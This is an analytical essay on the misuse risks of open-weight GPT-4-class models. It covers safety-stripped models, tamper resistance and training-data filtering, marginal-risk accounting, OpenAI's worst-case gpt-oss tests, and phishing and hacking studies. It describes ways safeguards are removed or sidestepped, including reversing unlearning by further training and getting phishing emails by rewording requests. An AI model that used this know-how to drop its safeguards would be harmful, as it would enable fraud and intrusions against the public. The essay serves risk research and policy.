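A rule against models designed for crime works well enough when the maker advertises that purpose. But two stripped versions of the same model can have practically the same abilities, and a maker whose model is removed can upload it again with a blander description. Banning all stripped models would close that loophole, but it would also take them away from security researchers and novelists. The ban would also be hard to enforce because, as Casper and colleagues note, platforms already struggle to find models that break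 their existing rules.

I think Hugging Face should at least remove the models that people advertise for attacks. This would do little harm to legitimate users, and the company's policy already seems to require it. But the models would probably still be easy to find.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer has much more control over a model before publishing its weights than afterward. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to find problems while Z.AI could still fix them. But it couldn't stop people from stripping the model once the weights were public, and stripped versions were on Hugging Face by October.

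Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel mention in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of stripped versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. They argue for stricter limits on the most capable models, whose weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would probably reduce the number of copies held by people who would misuse them, as long as no approved user leaked the weights. It would also make open weights much less useful, particularly to people without an institution to vouch for them, and it comes too late for GPT-4-class models, whose weights are already public.

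### Making safeguards harder to remove

Another approach is to build a model whose safeguards survive attempts to remove them, a property known as tamper resistance. Researchers usually test it by training the model further on harmful material and counting how many training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, it takes for the unwanted abilities to return. Any safeguard will fail with enough steps and data, so the practical aim is to make removal require a lot of both.

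Safeguards added at the end of training have done badly in these tests. Their developers often report that they hold for thousands of steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, and the longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Methods that try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed them with fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject were enough.

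This is probably because these methods hide knowledge without erasing it. That suggests removing the dangerous material from the training data instead, so that the model never learns it.

#### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary data, and the others on data without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

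The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the main training data. The strictest version discarded all of these documents. In a milder version, used for the final phase of training, a small language model classified the flagged documents, and the harmless ones were put back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

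O'Brien and colleagues then measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. A model could easily beat chance without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, while guessing randomly among the four options would give 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options.

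In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of those older safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

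The experiment has some important limits:

- **The models were weak.** They had a quarter as many weights as Gemma 3 27B, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to compete even with other models of their own size. Nobody can assume that the same filter would work as well on a GPT-4-class model, which learns from far more text and may piece together more from what remains.
- **A user can supply the missing knowledge.** When the researchers included a passage with the answer in the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard prevented this, but no combination survived an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. A person who has already found the right document needs the model less, though help with understanding it could still be worth something.
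- **Filtering works on knowledge and much less well on behaviour.** Other experiments removed abusive and otherwise harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model needs specific facts to help with a weapon. It can write a threat or a fraudulent email with nothing more than a good command of language.
- **10,000 steps isn't very many.** The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and Casper and colleagues think that such an attack may cost only tens of dollars.

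O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be finding the right text to train on. The question set and its accompanying documents are fairly harmless, yet they cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble, and an untrained person couldn't tell whether it was correct. This is plausible, but nobody has established how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

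#### Tamper resistance in 2026

Research since then has mostly strengthened the case for acting early in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. If the same were true of language models, filtering would become more useful as they grew, but proteins differ enough from text that the result may not carry over.

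*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) not only filtered out the unwanted text but also repeatedly pushed the model away from the subject while it learned everything else. The study used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much further training as one protected by filtering alone. That is a large gain, but the model had only one billion weights, and a developer would have to show that the method preserves useful knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind.

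This overlap is a problem for filtering in general, since much of the biology that could help an attacker is also useful to a doctor or a vaccine researcher. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such dual-use information is hard to filter well, but judges filtering safer than relying on the weak safeguards that developers add later. Results on full-sized models are scarce, and OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss failed.

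Filtering the training data for the next generation of open-weight models looks well worth its small drawbacks when the danger comes from specialist knowledge. It offers little protection against fraud or harassment. Developers have to filter the data before they train a model, so filtering can't remove anything from Llama 3.1 405B or the other GPT-4-class models that people already have on their computers.

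## How should the added harm of a release be counted?

Suppose a swindler uses a model stripped of its safety tuning to write an email, and a victim sends $500. That loss doesn't necessarily count against the model's release, because the swindler might have written a good email alone, or got one from a closed model by pretending to need it for staff training. Only the harm that wouldn't have happened without the release counts. This added harm is called the marginal risk, and much of the argument over open-weight models is about how large it is and what to compare it with.

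### Six steps

The usual starting point is a framework from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, which an analyst goes through separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Say exactly what the misuse is, who would do it and what resources they have. "Cybercrime" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program and writing malware are different jobs.
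2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add harm beyond what the existing tools allow and the existing defences stop.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

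Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models make the world more dangerous.

They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had had such tools for years and defenders could run them on their own code. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these easy to produce without skill, and many of the generators could run on a phone or laptop.

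The answer on software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. It relied on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that beat leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, so the score doesn't show which side gains, but a judgement about the models of early 2024 may no longer hold.

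Kapoor and colleagues point out that the framework also has no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and that it can't account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### A formula and an invented example

Kapoor and colleagues don't give a formula, but for harms that people can count, the reasoning fits on one line:

*added harm = (attempts × rise in success rate × damage per success) + harm from new attempts*

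"Attempts" are those people would have made anyway and now make with the model. The "rise in success rate" is how much more often these attempts succeed with the model than they would with the next-best tool. "New attempts" are those nobody would have made without the model, perhaps because they took too much time or skill, so all of the harm they cause counts.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Criminals send a million scam messages, and each success costs a victim $500. Without the model, 0.10% of the messages succeed, which is 1,000 victims. With the model, 0.12% succeed, which is 1,200. The model adds 200 victims and $100,000 of harm.

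Now suppose the criminals could also have used a closed model under some pretext, with a success rate of 0.118%. The open-weight model then adds only 0.002 percentage points, or 20 victims and $10,000. The model and the crimes are the same as before, but the added harm has fallen by 90% because the comparison has changed.

New attempts can matter more than either figure. If the model makes messages so cheap to write that criminals send another 200,000, the same 0.12% success rate means 240 more victims, who lose $120,000. That is more than the $100,000 from the improved success rate, even though there are only a fifth as many new messages as old ones. An analyst who measures only how persuasive the messages are will miss this. However, if the closed model would have made messages just as cheap, criminals would have sent the extra 200,000 anyway, so those messages don't count as new attempts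 in that comparison.

The closed model's success rate should also allow for the chance that its developer notices the pretext and blocks the account. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people do get around their safeguards, but it would be equally wrong to assume that the pretext always works.

For scams, someone could estimate all of these numbers, at least roughly. For a biological weapon, there are very few attempts, the damage could be enormous and nobody knows the success rate, so a slightly different guess can change the estimate by thousands of deaths. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has still attempted an estimate of deaths. Controlled biology trials can help estimate one of the numbers, the rise in the success rate, but only for the tasks they test.

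### Compared with what?

The most important choice is whether the comparison includes other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reports that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

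For GPT-4-class models, the two baselines give very different answers. A company that releases another one in late 2026 can truthfully say that the release adds almost no harm, because better models are already free to download. But to measure how much harm GPT-4-class models have added as a group, we have to compare them with what people could do before any such model was public.

Even the modest claim that one more model adds no harm holds only under certain conditions. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a similar claim by companies that may weaken their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. They argue that misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths,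 and they call the other two questionable. For example, a famous company's release could reach people who had never heard of a slightly better model from an obscure company.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the fullest public use of this reasoning in its study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025 with the model's weights. Developers had usually tested only whether the version they released refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what an attacker could turn the model into. They produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

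The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment, the ability to gather specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, so the study is better evidence of what a well-funded group could do than of what someone could do by downloading a model with its safety tuning removed.

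Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already public (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to stand in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This is like the scam example, where the attacker gives a closed model a pretext, with the generous assumption that the pretext always works.

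The comparison with o3 was also meant to show whether the altered gpt-oss reached OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful extra help to create known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the threshold, so if the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below it too.

#### Biology

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two were about equal on a set of outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The altered model did better than human experts at answering long written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

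It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often not by much. It roughly matched at least one of the others on three of OpenAI's four tests and was clearly ahead on the fourth. On the SecureBio tests it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

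This comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss special training but tested the other open-weight models without it, and those models might have improved too. However, the researchers admit that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, since their training data was limited and their supporting software was simple.

A more basic problem is that a test score doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Nobody knows how many more attacks, if any, would succeed if a model scored three points higher. The study provides indirect evidence about the rise in success in the formula, but it doesn't estimate the other quantities, including how many people would try.

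#### Computer security

The special training improved the model's computer security skills very little. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on contest problems in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system, and on simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a series of steps. The altered model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level problems, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher than both. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

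Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve about three quarters of the professional problems if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

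#### The filtered data

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pre-training data for dangerous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had made gpt-oss worse at biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but after they removed its refusals, it scored about the same as gpt-oss.

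This is the disappointing result for filtering mentioned earlier, but it is weak evidence against filtering in general. Halving the text on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, whereas the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed every document it flagged. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible upside, because if cutting the biology text had made little difference, an attacker might gain little by putting it back.

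#### The decision to release

Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, and OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. That decision seems reasonable on this evidence. Other open-weight models were nearly as good, and even if they hadn't been, gpt-oss would still have been no better overall than a model that OpenAI had placed below its danger threshold.

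But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach relies on internal rules and "a moving target", because the models used for comparison keep improving.

### When small additions become a large total

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. In the scam example, the open-weight model added $10,000 of harm because it raised the success rate by 0.002 percentage points. If fifty developers in turn each release a model that raises the rate by the same amount, each can truthfully report adding only $10,000 of harm. By the end, the success rate has doubled from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the scams cost victims an extra $500,000.

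The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the gradual build-up of risk to a "boiling frog", which fails to notice the water slowly getting hotter. It proposes deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring how much anyone adds to it. Wallace and colleagues likewise warn that, under their own method, a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear step up.

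Williams and colleagues add that judging risk relative to competitors can start a race to the bottom, because the least careful company sets the standard for everyone else. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly.

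They also give the legal analogy of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five responsible.

There are several replies to the objection:

- **A developer controls only its own release.** If an equally capable stripped model is already available, withholding another one protects almost nobody and costs legitimate users something. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar reasoning in their safety policies to justify possible cuts to their own safeguards. OpenAI promises that it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is a good reply when the models really are equivalent, but in the example above every model was slightly better than the last.
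- **The share may not be so small.** *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only three to ten companies develop the most advanced AI. One company's share of the risk should therefore be only three to ten times smaller than the total. This is a reply to the companies rather than to the objection, and it assumes that the shares are roughly equal. A model that trails the leaders may add much less.
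- **Defences improve too.** Banks, email providers and software companies don't stand still while fifty models come out, so adding up the increases overstates the total. But it's an open question whether they improve fast enough. Tse and colleagues treat danger as a contest between the two, in which a model crosses the line when the threat it creates outgrows what society can absorb.
- **Developers can measure both.** They can report how much a model adds to what is already public and also compare the total with a fixed limit. OpenAI came close to doing this with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases has changed what is safe to publish.

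The last reply is the best, but the limit has to be set early. If we discover after the fiftieth release that the total harm is too high, stopping the fifty-first prevents only another $10,000 of harm, because nobody can recall the first fifty.

### Sam Marks's test before release

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different rule in *Thoughts on open source AI*, a post apparently from late 2023. A developer could release any model once society was ready for it. The developer, the government or some third party (Marks left this open) would have to do three things first:

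1. Find out what significant new harms the model could cause. The testers should have everything that later users will have, including the ability to train the model further and access to the best closed models.
2. Disclose these harms to the government, a monitor or the people at risk.
3. Help to fix the weaknesses that the model would exploit. If it can write expert phishing messages, for example, people should first have a free tool that reliably detects them.

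Marks modelled this rule on how security researchers handle a flaw in encryption. They tell the affected companies, allow reasonable time for repairs and then publish. When Google broke a widely used method called SHA-1, it gave people 90 days to stop using it. Marks's rule is stricter because it has no deadline, so a developer would have to wait ten years if society needed that long to prepare for a model.

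For a weak model, the rule requires little more than an evaluation. Marks thought that Llama 2 probably enabled no significant new harm, so Meta could have released it immediately. Developers would never release a model that could destroy the world in a way nobody could prevent. Marks liked that people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. If open-weight models turn out to be harmless, developers can keep releasing them.

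He endorsed the idea only about 50%, mainly because he wasn't confident that a small staff testing for a few months would find every new harm that millions of users could find over years. A model could also become dangerous after its release if someone combined it with a better one. A commenter on the post thought it not that unlikely that better training and supporting software would let GPT-4 itself make a lot of money from cybercrime.

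Another commenter argued that the rule would amount to a ban, because nobody can prove that a model enables no new harms, small developers can't afford to try, and the banks or laboratories that need to improve their defences have no reason to hurry. Marks suggested fining those that delayed. A later comment proposed limiting the rule to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would at least spare small developers.

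The time available for repairs has also shrunk. To illustrate his idea, Marks imagined open-weight models always staying two years behind the best closed ones, which would let defenders use the better models to prepare. By early 2026 the lag was down to about four months. That is long enough for a company to fix a software flaw, but too short for anyone to make a country robust to engineered diseases.

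Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, which began with selected security partners, is probably the closest anyone has come to trying the idea. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

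This covers evaluation and disclosure, but little of the repair. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the safety evaluation with partners lasted two weeks, compared with the 90 days Google allowed for SHA-1. Marks also wanted someone to certify that society was ready, but Z.AI had no outside obligation to wait for that.

### The case for withholding some models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some models will be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", because they could materially help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They think openness had done far more good than harm until then, and they don't object to it in general.

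Much of their case concerns a standard argument for open software, that publishing a program helps defenders more than attackers. This is often true of ordinary software, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, programmers can usually fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the fixes to everyone.

Seger and colleagues think these advantages largely disappear with AI models. Researchers don't understand the models well enough to fix many of their faults, and fixing some harms requires changes to society as well as to the model. Users also have less reason to install a fix. An ordinary security update protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes an ability from the model, so a criminal will keep the old version. The conclusion is tentative because the balance depends on the model and the kind of harm.

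Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. A company could give outside researchers deeper access to a model on its own machines, or send the weights only to people it had vetted. The developer keeps some control under these options, but their main drawback is that it might use that control to choose friendly researchers or limit what they can study. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access, and that governments should enforce safety rules when the stakes are high enough.

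Kapoor and colleagues included this paper's discussion of cyberattacks among the six incomplete analyses. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that open models add harm before anyone treats the danger as established, while Seger and colleagues want developers to show more care before a release because it can't be undone. Waiting for evidence makes sense for a model that mostly helps people write better scam messages, since the losses from a mistake are limited and people can adapt. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the evidence could arrive too late.

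GPT-4 was on the safer side of that line in 2023, as far as Marks and Seger's group could tell. Seger and colleagues said they weren't claiming that existing models were already too risky. Marks thought OpenAI could have truthfully argued that GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to do significant damage. Two years later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, so the models that worried Seger and colleagues may not have been far away.

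## Would fraud and computer crime increase?

A GPT-4-class model without safety tuning probably makes fraud somewhat more common, because much of fraud is writing to people, which the model does well at almost no cost. It helps much less with computer break-ins, because it fails at the hard steps. Break-ins that use AI rose in late 2026, more than two years after models of this class became public, but newer models and better supporting software probably explain most of the rise.

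### Where the model helps a criminal

A scammer has to write a convincing message, often in a second language, send it to many people and keep up a conversation with anyone who answers. GPT-4 could do most of that writing in 2023. It was fluent in many languages, so clumsy grammar became a less reliable sign of a scam. OpenAI's security testers found that it could also tailor a message to the victim.

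The model's ability to keep up long conversations may help scammers more than the quality of its writing. In a romance or investment scam, the criminal may chat with a victim for weeks before asking for money, which limits how many victims one person can handle. Software can run hundreds of these conversations at once. GPT-4 made things up and could contradict its own story, which would put off some victims, but losing a few matters little to a criminal with enough conversations running.

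Most of the programming in a scam is routine too. A copy of a bank's login page is an ordinary web page, and a beginner could write a script that sorts replies. GPT-4 could write short programs like these.

### What refusals ever blocked

Safety tuning was never much of an obstacle to writing fraudulent emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email but would write the same text when asked only for an email. The models never refused to research the targets.

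It's hard to see how a developer could fix this. As Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. An email that invites a student to apply for a research job may be honest or may lead to a fake login page, and the model can't distinguish the two. A model strict enough to refuse to write it would also refuse legitimate recruiters.

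Refusals work better when a request is obviously harmful. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's study of the security risks of its Llama 3 models, found that the models complied with between 1% and 26% of clearly malicious requests, depending on the test.

Criminals could already get the emails by disguising their requests, and a stripped model saves them that trouble. This is especially useful in an automated scheme, where a refusal in the middle of a conversation could alert the victim.

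### A phishing experiment on real people

Heiding and colleagues also measured how well AI-written emails work. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and email lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them the truth afterwards.

The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25 and counted how many in each group clicked the link in their email.

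| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | existing spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Human experts | one email for the whole group, about research jobs | 54% |
| AI alone | a different email for each person, based on an automated web search | 54% |
| AI with human help | the same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

The automated search found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and described the wrong person 4% of the time. Of the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction, about 40% said the personal details made them trust the email.

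The difference between the control group and the others is too large to be luck. The comparison between AI and human experts is much less certain, since 54% of 25 people is only 13 or 14 clicks, and the true rate for the AI emails could easily be anywhere from 35% to 70%. The volunteers were mostly students and academics, who are well suited to an invitation to join a research project, and they were expecting emails from the researchers. Pensioners, for example, might have behaved quite differently.

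The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The control email was ordinary spam, so the gap between 12% and 54% mostly shows that a well-aimed email works better than a badly aimed one, whoever writes it. Human experts got the same result as the AI by sending everyone the same email.

The experiment used models that still had their safety tuning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, wrote the emails, and GPT-4o did the research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, and the researchers chose it because its emails were the most convincing in their comparisons. They cite several studies from the previous year in which AI needed a person's help to match human experts. The same is probably true of a GPT-4-class model, which can write a good phishing email but needs a person to edit some of its emails.

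Later work has used other methods. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), for example, showed volunteers AI-written and real phishing emails and asked how suspicious they looked. It avoided sending emails to the people they targeted, because that raises serious ethical problems. But people rating emails for suspicion are more alert than people clearing their inbox, so a test like this can't measure a click rate.

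### Cheaper messages matter more than better ones

The largest advantage of AI in Heiding and colleagues' experiment was that it saved time and money. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target when they did the same work by hand for four people. With AI and a human checker, it took under three minutes, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per email.

A criminal's average income from a fraudulent email is the chance of a click, multiplied by the chance that a click leads to a payment, multiplied by the average payment. One estimate used $136 as the average payment. There was no good estimate of how many clicks lead to a payment, so it used 2.35%, a figure from legitimate online marketing.

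On those numbers, an email from a human expert and one from the AI each bring in about $1.70. An expert who spends half an hour on each email earns about $3.50 an hour, which is less than the average wage in Russia. The researchers assumed that the automated system needs one minute per email, so it earns about $100 an hour after costs.

These figures are rough. They leave out the work of turning a click into money, an omission that Heiding and colleagues acknowledge makes every method look too profitable. They also assume the human expert spends half an hour on each email, although in the experiment one email went to a whole group. The system took about 260 hours to build, and on the middle estimate a criminal would need to target around 10,000 people to recover that cost.

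Still, the general conclusion is convincing. Most of the added harm would come from new fraud attempts against people on whom scammers would not previously have spent half an hour.

AI can also help defenders detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter impractical in an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

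It is much harder to say how much open-weight models have increased fraud. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, before any open-weight model was as good as GPT-4. Even a steep rise since then could be part of that trend.

### Longer conversations

Wan and colleagues at Meta tested a longer kind of deception, in which the model had to win the trust of a victim, played by another language model, over several messages. It then tried to persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. They used a helpful-only version of Llama 3.1 405B, which makes this one of the closest public tests of a GPT-4-class model without safety tuning.

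Four people graded a small sample of the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The Llama model averaged 2.62, and GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, averaged 2.90. Both scores are close to the grade for moderate persuasion.

The success rates from this test deserve little weight because Llama 3 70B acted as both the victim and the judge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, reports that the 405B model succeeded in 14% of its attempts and the much smaller 70B model in 24%. The 70B model may have scored higher only because it is good at persuading a copy of itself.

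### Meta's hacking trial

Wan and colleagues also ran the most relevant public trial of whether a GPT-4-class model helps people break into computers. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees. Half were offensive security professionals, who attack systems to test them, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice system with ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of each attack the volunteers completed, from surveying the network to gaining greater control of it.

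With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

The volunteers' results varied too much for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The 22% is also hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model in the first stage, so the novices may have improved through practice. But some volunteers may have hurried through the second stage because they had meetings, and others hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. Meta also had an interest in the result, since it published the study on the day it released the model.

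The trial makes it unlikely that Llama 3.1 405B turned beginners into competent hackers within an hour. It didn't test whether the model would help someone who used it for months, and the "novices" weren't typical beginners because they already had technical jobs at Meta.

The model did worse when it worked alone. Wan and colleagues simulated a ransomware attack by having it target a Windows server with known weaknesses. In 85 runs it was good at finding which services the server was running and sometimes recognised a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. The researchers used simple instructions and no special software or training, and they acknowledged that a skilled attacker might have got further.

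### The rise in attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model carry out an attack. A person sets a goal, and the program breaks it into tasks, runs hacking tools, reads the results and chooses the next move. Security specialists originally built these programs to test their clients' defences.

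*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the NCSC said attackers were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to closed models.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks were new, and that the NCSC thought the AI tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

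That is only partly reassuring, because many organisations don't follow good practice, and some have survived only because nobody took the trouble to attack them. If an attack takes almost no effort or money, attackers no longer need to be selective about their targets.

The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that, according to the bureau, AI-assisted campaigns had targeted organisations worldwide since at least October, including government and law enforcement. The bureau announced no arrests. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been, and that people still chose the targets and supervised the work in the campaigns documented so far.

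The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, without giving a number or distinguishing attempted break-ins from successful ones. Attempts can far outnumber successes. In one October campaign, which the security company CrowdStrike attributed to a group based in China, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and got far enough to plant malware at nine.

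Other evidence of the rise is weaker. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms say AI has given them more work than they can handle, though others in the industry disagree.

#### How much of this could a 2023-level model have done?

The timing suggests that GPT-4-class models weren't enough to cause a large rise in attacks. One such model, Llama 3.1 405B, had been free to download since July 2024. Yet on 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

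The framework at the centre of the FBI's warnings came out only in July 2026, so another possible explanation is that an older model could have done the same work with the right software around it. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers were getting good results with "older models", and Johnson gives DeepSeek's models as an example. In one case an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave the model only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a common type of flaw.

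But an "older" model can still be better than GPT-4. DeepSeek's models range from slightly above GPT-4's level, in December 2024, to far beyond it. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023 couldn't recover when a step went wrong, and a framework depends on a model that can. Better software would probably have helped GPT-4 with the easiest targets, but GPT-4 probably couldn't have carried out many attacks like the one in Argentina.

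As with stripped models, taking the frameworks down does little to stop them spreading. GitHub removed the most prominent one on 8 October. The Hacker News reports that by late November, 8,427 of its control panels had been visible on the public internet, and 7,596 of those first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, but the software was clearly still spreading.

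### Did the criminals need stripped models?

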